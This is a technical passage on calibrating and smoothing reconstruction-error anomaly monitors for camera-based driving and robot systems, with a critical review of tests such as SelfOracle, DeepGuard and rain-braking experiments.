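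Conditions can also change after calibration. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates several scores for an inspection robot, including pixel reconstruction error, and warns that thresholds from earlier data may no longer suit later conditions. If a car now drives at dusk more often than it did during calibration, the engineer can give the dusk frames in the calibration data more weight when calculating p-values. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, this weighting can't make up for conditions missing from the calibration data altogether.

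### From a percentage to alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so even a 1% false alarm rate means 360 flagged frames every hour in which nothing is wrong. At 30 frames a second, it means 1,080.

If the frames were independent, an alarm would go off about every ten seconds. But flagged frames usually come in clusters, because whatever makes one frame hard to reconstruct is still there in the next. The 360 frames might be twelve three-second episodes or a single 36-second drive through a tunnel. A driver would notice twelve interruptions in the first case and one in the second, so counting separate alarms is more useful than counting flagged frames. Stocco and colleagues assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, and they ignore repeated alarms while it is running.

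A limit of one flagged frame an hour would mean a rate of 1 in 36,000. The quantile procedure would need at least 35,999 calibration scores, and an hour of consecutive frames contains far less information than that many independent frames would. The gamma distribution from SelfOracle gives a threshold of about 0.092, but this depends on the shape of the far tail, where there may be no data to check it.

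Combining evidence from several frames can also reduce false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos consider a single p-value too sensitive, so they combine many in a statistical test. Averaging the frame scores is simpler, but the averages need their own threshold.

### Missed anomalies and the meaning of a high error

These procedures use no abnormal images, so they cannot control how many anomalies the monitor misses. If the score were a random number, a conformal threshold would still flag at most 5% of normal frames, as intended, but it would also flag only about 5% of frames showing snowstorms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) acknowledges that its own conformal threshold does not prove that attacks can be told apart from normal data. The guarantee in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) likewise limits only the chance of a false alarm during a successful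 robot run.

The small obstacle from the earlier illustration adds 0.0019 to the error. With SelfOracle's gamma distribution and the 1% threshold, adding the obstacle to every frame would raise the share of flagged frames from 1% to only about 1.4%. The monitor would have the false alarm rate it was designed for but would miss the obstacle in nearly every frame.

Ward and colleagues' robot shows the same problem with real data. With thresholds set in the same way, the reconstruction error caught 45.8% of the failed runs, and a score based on the uncertainty of a model that predicts the robot's next observation caught 95.1%.

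A high threshold can also delay the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many abnormal scores stayed below it until late in the run.

Mittag and colleagues also caution against reading a reconstruction error as a probability that the input is abnormal. For example, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) note in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that fine detail that a VAE cannot reproduce raises the score even if it does not affect the controller's output.

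A frame's p-value is the fraction of normal frames that score at least as high, not the probability that the frame is abnormal, which also depends on how common abnormal frames are. If 36 of the 36,000 frames in an hour are abnormal, a monitor that catches 90% of them with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 32 abnormal frames and 360 normal ones, so only about 8% of the flagged frames are abnormal.

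## Averaging over frames, exposure jitter and the cost in delay

Even when nothing in the scene moves, a camera's frames differ slightly, and so do their frame scores. If a monitor compares each score with the threshold separately, a single camera adjustment can set off the alarm. The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the last $k$ frames and compare this average, the window score, with the threshold. (From here on, $k$ is the window length and no longer a rank.) Averaging suppresses brief fluctuations, but it delays the alarm for a real change and cannot remove every effect of the camera.

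### Why frames of a still scene differ

Most cameras set their own exposure. *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (Shim, Oh and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest method as measuring the image's average brightness and steering it towards the middle of the range, such as 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The camera can change the exposure time, which affects motion blur, or the gain, which amplifies the sensor's signal along with its noise. Higher gain can therefore raise the reconstruction error even when the brightness stays the same. For example, if higher gain doubles the standard deviation of the noise from 0.02 to 0.04, the error rises by about 0.0012, because the autoencoder can rebuild almost none of the noise.

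These corrections always come a little late because the camera must record a badly exposed frame before it can react. Shim and colleagues note that a strong correction catches up quickly but may overshoot and oscillate. For example, a camera in a car leaving a tunnel might record a few frames that are too bright and then a few that are too dark. *JOCA* (2025), a paper on designing cameras together with their control software, simulated abrupt switches between day and night. When the scene turned bright, a controller that relied on the previous frame's brightness often saturated the image, so pixels reached their maximum value and detail was lost.

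Lighting is another cause. Many lamps on mains electricity brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second, too fast for people to notice, but a short exposure catches only part of the cycle. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *BurstDeflicker* that most consumer cameras also expose the rows of an image at slightly different times, so the flicker appears as dark bands. Their simulated camera reads 512 rows in 3.2 to 5.1 milliseconds, about a third to a half of the flicker cycle of a lamp on a 50 Hz supply. The bands may move from one frame to the next.

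Qu and colleagues photographed 369 still scenes in bursts of ten frames. Exposures of 1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second showed the flicker, while exposures of 1/50 or 1/60 averaged it out, but such long exposures blur anything that moves. Other light in the scene makes the flicker less visible. In their model, a lamp that drops to half its usual level darkens the image by 50% if it is the only light source, but by 10% if the other light is four times as strong.

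Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, tested how such changes affect an object detector. They filmed a still scene of model people and cars and ran the detector YOLOv5 on every frame. They measured the change in the number of correctly detected objects from one frame to the next, as a share of the objects present. With compressed video, the largest change was 17.4%. Using uncompressed frames reduced it to 13.0%, and flicker-free lighting reduced it further to 8.7%.

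Paul and colleagues then compared two limits on how long the camera could expose each frame. The largest change was 13.0% with a limit of 1/4 second and 8.7% with a limit of 1/120 second. In their explanation, a higher limit gives the camera more exposure times to choose from, so consecutive frames can differ more.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The percentages match whole numbers out of 23, so the difference between the two limits may be only three objects versus two in the worst pair of frames. The statistical test compared average counts, not the size of the fluctuations. Paul and colleagues also did not know which exposure times the camera used. Their results show that a detector's output can vary when the scene does not, but not how much an autoencoder's error would vary.

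No single exposure time suits every light source. *PaniCar* (2025) filmed a car with flashing emergency lights in the dark, at exposures from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. The longer the exposure, the less stable an object detector's confidence became. Emergency lights flash much more slowly than mains lamps flicker, so even 1/30 of a second is too short to average over whole flashes.

Brightness changes are a known problem for methods that compare pixels. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) tested programs that store video only when something seems to be happening. When the lighting changed suddenly, two motion-detection programs stored 95.0% and 80.5% of the frames in which nothing was happening. When the camera shook by up to four pixels, another program, which subtracts one frame from the next, stored all of them. Programs that used an object detector never stored more than 28.3%. An autoencoder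 trained on footage with similar brightness changes should cope better than the motion-detection programs, since it can learn to reconstruct some of those changes.

### What a moving average does to the scores

If $e_t$ is the score of frame $t$, the window score is

$$w_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} e_{t-i}.$$

A spike of height $h$ in one frame raises the window score by $h/k$ for $k$ frames. With $k = 30$ at 10 frames a second, a spike of 0.06 raises the score by only 0.002, for three seconds.

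Averaging also reduces random noise in the scores. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from frame to frame, the noise in the window score over $k$ frames has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, which is about 18% of $\sigma$ for 30 frames.

Neighbouring video frames usually have similar errors, however, which makes averaging less effective. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring scores is $\rho$, and the correlation between scores $j$ frames apart is $\rho^j$. Adding up the covariances of all pairs in the window gives

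$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)\rho^{j}\right].$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $k = 30$, the bracket is about 7.7, and the standard deviation of the window score is 51% of the original. The 30 frames reduce the noise only as much as four independent frames would. Reducing the standard deviation to 18% of the original would take about 270 frames, or 27 seconds at 10 frames a second.

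Ignoring this correlation leads to false alarms. *DOODLER* (Kent, 2021) proposes testing a stream of images by averaging the reconstruction errors of $n$ samples and dividing the excess over the normal mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This is correct for independent samples, such as images taken far apart in time. For 30 consecutive frames with a neighbour correlation of 0.8, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ understates the standard deviation of the average by a factor of 2.8, so a test designed to give false alarms 1% of the time would give them about 20% of the time.

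### How long the alarm takes

A lasting rise in the error passes through the average in full, but only after $k$ frames. Suppose a shift raises every frame score by $\Delta$. After $m$ frames, the window contains $m$ raised scores, so the window score has risen by $m\Delta/k$. The alarm goes off when this exceeds the margin $M$ between the normal window score and the threshold. The detection delay is therefore approximately

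$$D \approx k\,\frac{M}{\Delta} \text{ frames}, \qquad \text{provided that } \Delta > M.$$

Suppose the normal score is 0.040 and the threshold is 0.055, a margin of 0.015. With $k = 30$, a shift that raises the score by 0.030, to 0.070, reaches the threshold after 15 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 10 frames a second. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 20 metres in that time. A rise of 0.060 would shorten the delay to 0.75 seconds, and a rise of 0.020 would lengthen it to 2.25 seconds. A rise of less than 0.015 would never set off the alarm unless noise pushed the average over the threshold.

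These delays assume a fixed margin, but averaging makes a smaller one possible. Suppose the scores of normal frames follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.010. A false alarm rate of 1% then requires a margin of 0.023 for single frames, but only 0.012 for windows of 30 frames with a neighbour correlation of 0.8. After a lasting rise of 0.015, about 20% of single frames would exceed their threshold, compared with about 74% of windows containing only frames from after the rise. The single-frame monitor might still give its first alarm sooner, but its alarms would come and go, making them hard to tell from ordinary false alarms.

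The delay also depends on the scores just before the shift. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) monitors errors in predicting the paths of vehicles. It uses a worst-case average delay, which assumes that the shift begins at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable errors. For a moving average, the least favourable case is a run of unusually low scores before the shift. If the 30 frames before the shift had scored 0.030 instead of 0.040, the delay in the first example would be 19 frames instead of 15.

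That paper also measures the average time until a false alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that stricter control of false alarms often means a longer delay. Both papers allow normal errors to alternate between distinct modes. An autoencoder's errors could alternate in a similar way when a car moves between an empty motorway and a tree-lined road. A margin based on the overall average would then be too small for one road and too large for the other.

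### What averaging leaves behind

Exposure jitter, the short-lived brightness changes that come from automatic settings or flickering light, raises the average error even if the brighter and darker frames balance out. If the autoencoder cannot rebuild an offset $b$ in every pixel, and the image was already brighter than its reconstruction by $\bar r$ on average, the earlier formula for the error becomes

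$$E(x+b) = E(x) + 2b\bar r + b^2.$$

Over many frames, positive and negative offsets cancel in the middle term. The last term is never negative, so it does not cancel, and its average is the variance of the offsets.

In the earlier illustration, a brightness offset of 0.05 added either 0.0045 or 0.0005 to the error, depending on the image. If the offset alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the increase alternates between the same two values and averages 0.0025, which is the variance of the offset (0.05²). This average is larger than the 0.0019 that the small obstacle added, and a longer window would not reduce it.

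The threshold therefore has to include this constant increase. An engineer can set it using window scores from nominal footage, recorded by the same kind of camera with its automatic settings switched on. Footage with locked exposure would make the threshold too low, while single-frame scores would usually make it too high because they are noisier than window scores. Calibrating on windows requires more footage. An hour at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames but only 1,200 non-overlapping windows of 30 frames, and even neighbouring windows are not fully independent.

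Training on images with varied brightness can also reduce the increase itself, as can using Pomerleau's correlation score, which uniform offsets don't change as long as no pixels saturate.

Slow changes in exposure are harder to deal with. As dusk falls, the camera may raise its gain over several minutes, which affects every frame in a three-second window about equally. A monitor could subtract a running average of recent scores, but that would also subtract real changes that develop slowly, such as thickening fog.

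*MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) uses a running average of this kind to detect unusual amounts of motion in surveillance video. It stops updating the average while the motion is above a limit, so that an unusual event does not become part of the baseline. This would help with sudden events, but fog that thickened slowly enough might never reach the limit. In *Smart Surveillance*, one of the motion programs gradually absorbed a person standing at a table into its background, and stored only 74% of the 27-second event.

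Averaging can also fail to remove flicker if the window does not cover a whole number of flicker cycles. When a camera records 30 frames a second under a lamp that flickers at 100 Hz, the pattern repeats every three frames. If the scores rise and fall as a sine wave, averaging over 30 frames cancels the fluctuation completely, while averaging over 10 frames leaves a tenth of its amplitude.

At 10 frames a second, a lamp flickering at 100 Hz completes exactly ten cycles between frames, so every frame captures it at the same point in its cycle. But if the mains runs slightly slow and the lamp flickers at 99.9 Hz, that point shifts a little with each frame, and the brightness of the images rises and falls over ten seconds. A 30-frame average covers only three seconds of this and leaves about 86% of the fluctuation.

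Averaging the images before running the autoencoder, instead of averaging the scores, reduces the constant increase from jitter because the offsets cancel before the squaring. It also hides brief objects much more. An object that appears in one of $k$ frames differs from the background by only $\delta/k$ in the averaged image, so its squared difference shrinks by a factor of $k^2$, compared with $k$ when the scores are averaged. For 30 frames, these factors are 900 and 30.

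Averaging images also blurs anything that moves. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 40 metres in three seconds, so averaging images from its camera over that time would blend different stretches of road. For a linear autoencoder, the error of the averaged image is never higher than the average of the separate errors, which makes real changes easier to miss. The method is therefore better suited to a fixed camera watching a still scene.

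### Averaging magnifies whatever order the scores have

Averaging makes a useful score better, but it makes a misleading score worse. Suppose normal and abnormal frame scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a random abnormal score and a random normal one then has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

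$$A_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging $k$ independent frames leaves the means unchanged and divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{k}$, so the new AUROC is

$$A_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_1)\right).$$

For a frame AUROC of 0.70, $\Phi^{-1}(0.70)$ is 0.524. Averaging over nine frames raises this to 1.573, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94. If the frame AUROC is 0.30, the same calculation gives about 0.06. An AUROC of 0.50 stays at 0.50 however many frames go into the average.

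Correlation between frames weakens the effect of averaging in both directions. With a neighbour correlation of 0.8, averaging nine frames raises 0.70 to only about 0.76 and lowers 0.30 to only about 0.24.

Reversed scores occur in practice, for example with blurred images. In the rain tests of Yamaç and colleagues, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.440. If the same score distributions applied to video, averaging nine independent frames per window would lower the AUROC to about 0.33. The monitor would rank more of the rainy windows below the sunny ones, although its smoother scores might look more trustworthy to an engineer.

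*Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that smoothing the frame scores raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.68 for one version of its method and from 0.63 to 0.71 for another. The method scores video with the help of a language model's descriptions, not with an autoencoder. By the formula, both gains are about what averaging three independent frames would give, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

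Averaging can also lower the AUROC when an anomaly is shorter than the window. If only two of the nine independent frames in a window are abnormal, the average difference from a normal window shrinks to two ninths of its single-frame value, but the noise shrinks only to a third of its single-frame value. A single-frame AUROC of 0.70 then falls to about 0.64.

### Other ways to combine frames

A moving average is only one way to combine frame scores. The common alternatives respond differently to spikes and to small, lasting changes:

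- An exponential average gives the newest score a fixed weight $\lambda$ and the previous average the rest: $a_t = \lambda e_t + (1-\lambda)a_{t-1}$. It requires no stored window, but old scores never disappear from it entirely.
- A median takes the middle score in the window, so the size of an extreme score doesn't matter.
- A vote raises the alarm when a chosen number of the last $n$ frames exceed the threshold.
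- A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess over a normal level and falls back towards zero when the scores are normal.

Mittag and colleagues give the formula for a CUSUM as

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - c),$$

where $\nu$ is the normal average score and $c$ is a slack that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm goes off when $g_t$ exceeds its own threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) applies the same rule to a martingale, a number that grows when many p-values are small.

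We can compare the methods on a made-up sequence of scores from one camera. Every frame before frame 13 scores 0.04, except frame 6, where a reflection raises the score to 0.10. From frame 13 onwards, a lasting shift raises every score to 0.07. The mean, median and vote use the last five frames, the exponential average uses $\lambda = 0.2$, and the CUSUM uses $\nu = 0.04$ and $c = 0.01$. Every method has a threshold of 0.055, which the CUSUM applies to an accumulated sum.

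| Method | Highest value due to the spike | Alarm for the lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 0.100 (false alarm) | Frame 13 |
| Mean | 0.052 | Frame 15 |
| Exponential average | 0.052 | Frame 15 |
| Median | 0.040 | Frame 15 |
| Vote, four of five | One vote | Frame 16 |
| CUSUM | 0.050 | Frame 15 |

The single-frame monitor reacts two frames sooner but gives a false alarm. The exponential average reaches the threshold at frame 15 only because it still includes some of the spike. Without that, it would need one more frame. A three-out-of-five vote would give the same alarms as the median, because the median of five scores exceeds the threshold exactly when at least three of them do.

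The methods differ more when the spike is larger. If the reflection raised the score to 0.30, the mean, the exponential average and the CUSUM would all give false alarms, and the CUSUM would stay above its threshold for 20 frames if the shift did not follow. The median and the vote would still not give one, whatever the spike's height.

If the lasting shift raised the score only to 0.054, just below the threshold, the other methods would never raise an alarm, but the CUSUM would gain 0.004 per frame and raise one at the fourteenth frame of the shift.

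This sensitivity makes the CUSUM vulnerable to an incorrect normal level. Suppose an engineer measured $\nu$ on footage without jitter and set the slack to 0.002. If jitter raised the average error by 0.0025, the sum would grow by an average of 0.0005 per frame, and the alarm would go off after about eleven seconds of normal driving.

In Mittag and colleagues' simulated spacecraft landing, the CUSUM performed poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.495. It took 145.5 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 130.3 for an autoencoder. A detector that used several statistics from a rolling window, such as means, variances and slopes, had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49.2 steps. The CUSUM's scores also tended to rise during normal landings, which may have hidden some real changes. These detectors received measurements such as position and speed, not images, so the ranking might be different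 for reconstruction errors.

### Brief anomalies that each method misses

A real obstacle that is visible for one frame can produce the same score as a reflection, so any of these methods that removes the reflection also removes the obstacle.

Suppose an animal runs past the camera and raises the score to 0.10 for two frames. With the settings above, the mean, the exponential average and the CUSUM would detect it, but the median and the vote would not. If the animal raised the score only to 0.07, all five would miss it, although the single-frame monitor would detect it.

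The longer the window, the longer an event must last to be detected. With $k = 30$ and a margin of 0.015, a moving average detects an obstacle that raises the score by 0.03 only if it is in view for more than 15 frames. If the obstacle raised the score by 0.15, more than three frames would be enough. A median over 30 frames would still need the obstacle in view for about half the window, or 1.5 seconds, however much it raised the score.

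An even stricter rule is to require an unbroken run of suspicious results. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017), which looks for false position reports from aircraft, raised an alarm only after 5, 10 or 15 suspicious windows in a row. The false alarm rate was lowest with 15. However, one normal-looking window during an anomaly restarts the count.

### Choosing the window length

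The limits on $k$ depend on the largest spike to ignore, the smallest lasting shift to detect and the time available to detect it. Suppose the margin is 0.015 and harmless spikes reach 0.10 above normal. A moving average ignores them if $0.10/k$ is less than 0.015, so $k$ must be at least 7. If the camera runs at 10 frames a second and a shift of 0.03 must set off the alarm within a second, $k$ can be at most 20.

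If flicker makes the scores repeat every three frames, averaging over a multiple of three frames, such as 9 or 12, would cancel that fluctuation. The engineer then has to recalculate the threshold for the chosen window, because the margin depends on $k$, and check the limits again.

Sometimes no value of $k$ works. If the monitor also has to detect an object that raises the score by 0.02 for only four frames, the window has to be shorter than about 5.3 frames, which is too short to average out the spikes.

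One solution is to use more than one window. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over different time-frames, because some changes are sudden, such as the lights failing in a warehouse, and others are slow, such as plants growing around a farm robot. A short window with a high threshold could catch large, sudden changes, and a long window with a lower threshold could catch small, lasting ones. The two together give more false alarms than either alone, so to keep the total rate at or below 1%, the engineer could set each threshold for a rate of 0.5%. The four-frame object would still go undetected if it scored no higher than a harmless spike.

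## What tests in driving and robot control found

Stocco and colleagues tested their monitor, SelfOracle, on 72 simulated drives to see whether its alarms came a few seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Later tests covered emergency braking, spacecraft landing and robot arms. In most of these, changed images were fairly easy to detect but were a poor guide to whether the vehicle or robot would fail.

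### SelfOracle's 72 drives

Stocco and colleagues used three steering networks. DAVE-2 and Epoch are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. Chauffeur also has a memory and bases each steering angle on the previous 100 images. Each network drove two laps of each of three tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) in eight conditions. One had the same sunshine as the training data, four added rain, snow, fog or a day and night cycle, and three combined that cycle with one kind of weather. The light and weather changed gradually over 60 seconds, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second.

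SelfOracle compares the plain mean of the previous $k$ reconstruction errors with the threshold from the fitted gamma distribution. This is the window score without the current frame. The paper gives no value for $k$, so the results can't show which window length works best.

The researchers recorded the drives and cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A window counted as anomalous if a misbehaviour came 50 frames after it ended, leaving over four seconds to react. Windows with no misbehaviour ahead counted as normal, even if they showed heavy snow. The test therefore measured how well SelfOracle predicted failures, not whether it recognised bad weather.

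The study compared four autoencoders: one with a single hidden layer, a deeper one with five layers, a convolutional one and a VAE. It also tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which predicted each frame from the frames before it, and the researchers' own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares features of an image with those of stored training images. The table gives the totals for all three steering networks, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%.

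| Method | AUROC | Misbehaviours caught | False positives, changed conditions | False positives, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Single hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The VAE caught 405 of 526 misbehaviours but also gave 1,027 false alarms, so its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was only 28%. With the threshold set for a target false positive rate of 1%, it caught 56% of misbehaviours, and its actual false positive rate in changed conditions fell to 5.2%.

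The paper's introduction pairs the 77% figure with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but in the results, the setting that caught 77% had a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

The LSTM ranked the windows almost as well as the VAE but caught less than a tenth of the misbehaviours. Its threshold was evidently too high, since it gave no false alarms in sunshine, and a lower one would have caught more. The convolutional autoencoder's results are harder to explain. It caught under 4% of misbehaviours and gave false alarms more often in sunshine than in changed conditions. This may be because fog or darkness made some images easier to reconstruct.

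### How often the alarm would sound

The 11.9% false positive rate understates how often a driver would get an alarm in bad weather, because Stocco and colleagues did not count repeated false alarms.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how many repeated alarms they leave out. At the 1% setting, the convolutional autoencoder gave no alarms, so its total of 16,242 should include every normal window. The VAE's total at the 5% setting is 8,649. If the 7,593 missing windows were all repeated alarms, the VAE's error exceeded the threshold in about 53% of normal windows, and the alarm would have sounded during about half of the driving that led to no crash. The alarms were reasonable as warnings of unfamiliar weather, but a driver would probably soon ignore them.

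The monitor's precision depends on how well the driving network drives. On the same tracks and in the same conditions, Chauffeur had 121 misbehaviours, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The VAE caught 81% of Chauffeur's misbehaviours, slightly more than for the other two, but its precision was only 20%, compared with 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch. A monitor that uses only images can raise an alarm in rain even when the network is driving well. As driving networks improve, a larger share of its alarms will be false unless the engineer adds the conditions that the new network can handle to the nominal data.

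According to the abstract, SelfOracle can also predict misbehaviours up to six seconds ahead. To test this, Stocco and colleagues lengthened the gap between the window and the misbehaviour, and performance declined only slightly. They caution that the small decline may be partly due to the tracks, where the weather was designed to worsen smoothly. When rain builds up for many seconds before a crash, the images look unusual long before the car is in trouble, but they would give no such warning of a child running into the road.

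### Connecting the alarm to the brakes

SelfOracle's alarms never changed what the car did, because the researchers calculated them from recordings. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, connected a similar monitor to the car. They used the same simulator and trained their own copies of the same three steering networks. The response depended on the size of the reconstruction error:

- From 0.05, the system waited to see whether the problem passed, and above 0.055 it gave the driver a lane departure warning.
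- From 0.059, it also slowed the car.
- From 0.069, where they had seen most of the collisions, it could also make an emergency stop and hand control to the driver.

A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive, because a brief rise in the error does not stop the car. But the three levels suit only this simulator and these autoencoders, since another camera could produce an error of 0.07 on an ordinary road.

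Hussain and colleagues' VAE caught 80% of misbehaviours with Epoch, 84% with DAVE-2 and 94% with Chauffeur, with false positive rates of 13%, 15% and 10%. They report that the safety measures then prevented 88% to 91% of the misbehaviours the VAE had predicted. Multiplying the detection and prevention rates for each network gives about 71%, 74% and 85% of all misbehaviours prevented. These figures are hard to check, because once a car has slowed down or stopped, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed.

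Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle. However, their figures for SelfOracle are identical to those Stocco and colleagues had published, which came from different drives and separately trained networks. The difference in performance could be due to the drives as much as to the monitor.

They also seem to misunderstand SelfOracle's "healing period" when they criticise it for starting its recovery only after a misbehaviour. In the SelfOracle paper, the healing period is the 60 frames after each crash, which the researchers left out of the count while the car got back on the road.

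### Rain and emergency braking

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a more elaborate way of turning a VAE's errors into an alarm. In their simulation, a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and another decides how hard to brake. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, and the training images used values from 0 to 20. The rain affects the camera images but not the tyres' grip, so any crash it causes is due to the distance estimate. The average error in normal tests was 0.56 metres, but in one episode with heavier rain the estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, and the car hit the stopped car.

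For each frame, the monitor works as follows:

1. The VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and the monitor draws $N$ codes from it.
2. The decoder turns each code into a reconstruction, and the monitor measures its squared error against the original frame.
3. The monitor converts each error to a p-value.
4. It combines the $N$ p-values into a single number, the martingale $M$, which is large when many p-values are small.
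5. A CUSUM accumulates the logarithm of $M$ from frame to frame and sets off the alarm.

The formula for the martingale is

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon .$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is fixed at 0.5, each p-value multiplies the product by $0.5/\sqrt{p_i}$. A p-value of 0.25 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. Ten p-values of 0.01 multiply to about 9.8 million. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data, each factor averages 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The integral averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose one.

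If the p-values were also independent, the product would exceed a number $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. Cai and Koutsoukos treat them as independent, but all $N$ reconstructions come from the same frame, so their errors are likely to be similar. Suppose a normal frame is slightly hard to reconstruct and all ten of its p-values are 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the product is 3,125. Independent p-values would produce a product this high at most once in 3,125 frames. But if each frame's ten p-values are nearly the same, about one normal frame in 20 will reach it. The martingale therefore gives no usable false alarm rate here, and the monitor depends on choosing the CUSUM's slack and threshold well.

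Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes. The rain setting rose gradually past 20 in 92 of them and stayed below 20 in the other 108. With each of six combinations of $N$, slack and threshold, the monitor detected all 92 shifts and gave at most two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes. Four combinations gave no false alarms. On average, the monitor raised the alarm 17.6 to 19.8 frames after the rain setting passed 20, which is just under a second at 20 frames a second. The rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so it would have climbed by only about 2 to 10 points over 19 frames. A car that had not started to brake would cover about 25 metres in that time.

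These results are strong, but the test was narrow. The researchers chose the slack and threshold by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate episodes for that search. The 108 normal episodes also add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, if each lasted about seven seconds like the one they describe in detail. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

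One of the normal episodes shows what might cause a false alarm. About five seconds in, the car passed a speed limit sign that made no difference to the braking but was new to the VAE, which could not reconstruct it accurately. The p-values fell and the martingale rose, then both recovered after the car passed the sign.

Drawing more codes from the same frame doesn't help with the sign, because every reconstruction lacks it. It also slows the monitor, which took about 19 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card with $N = 5$, 37 with $N = 10$ and 75 with $N = 20$. The camera delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds, so $N = 20$ is too slow for this braking system, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the method as fast enough for real-time use.

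### A comparison of window lengths

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a detector that does use a window of frames, based on deep support vector data description (deep SVDD). Deep SVDD trains a network to map every normal image close to one central point, and an image's score is its squared distance from that point. Each frame gives one p-value, and the martingale combines the p-values of the last $N$ frames. This detector was less affected by the speed limit sign and took only about 2 milliseconds per frame, whatever the window length.

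The table shows the results on the same 200 episodes. The detector missed none of the shifts.

| Window (frames) | Threshold for the logarithm of $M$ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 |

Surprisingly, the longer windows gave earlier alarms. Among the settings with one false alarm, the delay fell from 20.9 frames to 14.4 and then 12.0 as the window grew. This is probably because a longer window can reach its threshold with less evidence per frame. A threshold of 9 over five frames requires an average of 1.8 per frame, while 16 over 20 frames requires only 0.8. The rain increased gradually, so the weak early evidence was enough to trigger an alarm with the longer window.

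A sudden shift might give a different result, because the first few frames would already provide strong evidence and would fill a short window sooner. The settings also differ by only one or two false alarms, so the comparison is rough. The best length might be different for a moving average of reconstruction errors, because deep SVDD does not reconstruct images.

### Painted roads

In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor against an attack in which someone paints black lines on the road so that a steering network follows them instead of its route. They ran 105 episodes with the lines in various positions. The monitor raised an alarm in every episode, although the car crashed in only 69.

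All 105 alarms correctly detected an altered road, but 36 of them were false as predictions of a crash, a precision of 66%. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell harmful attacks from harmless ones using images alone. They tested no unpainted roads in this experiment, so they could not measure a false alarm rate for normal driving.

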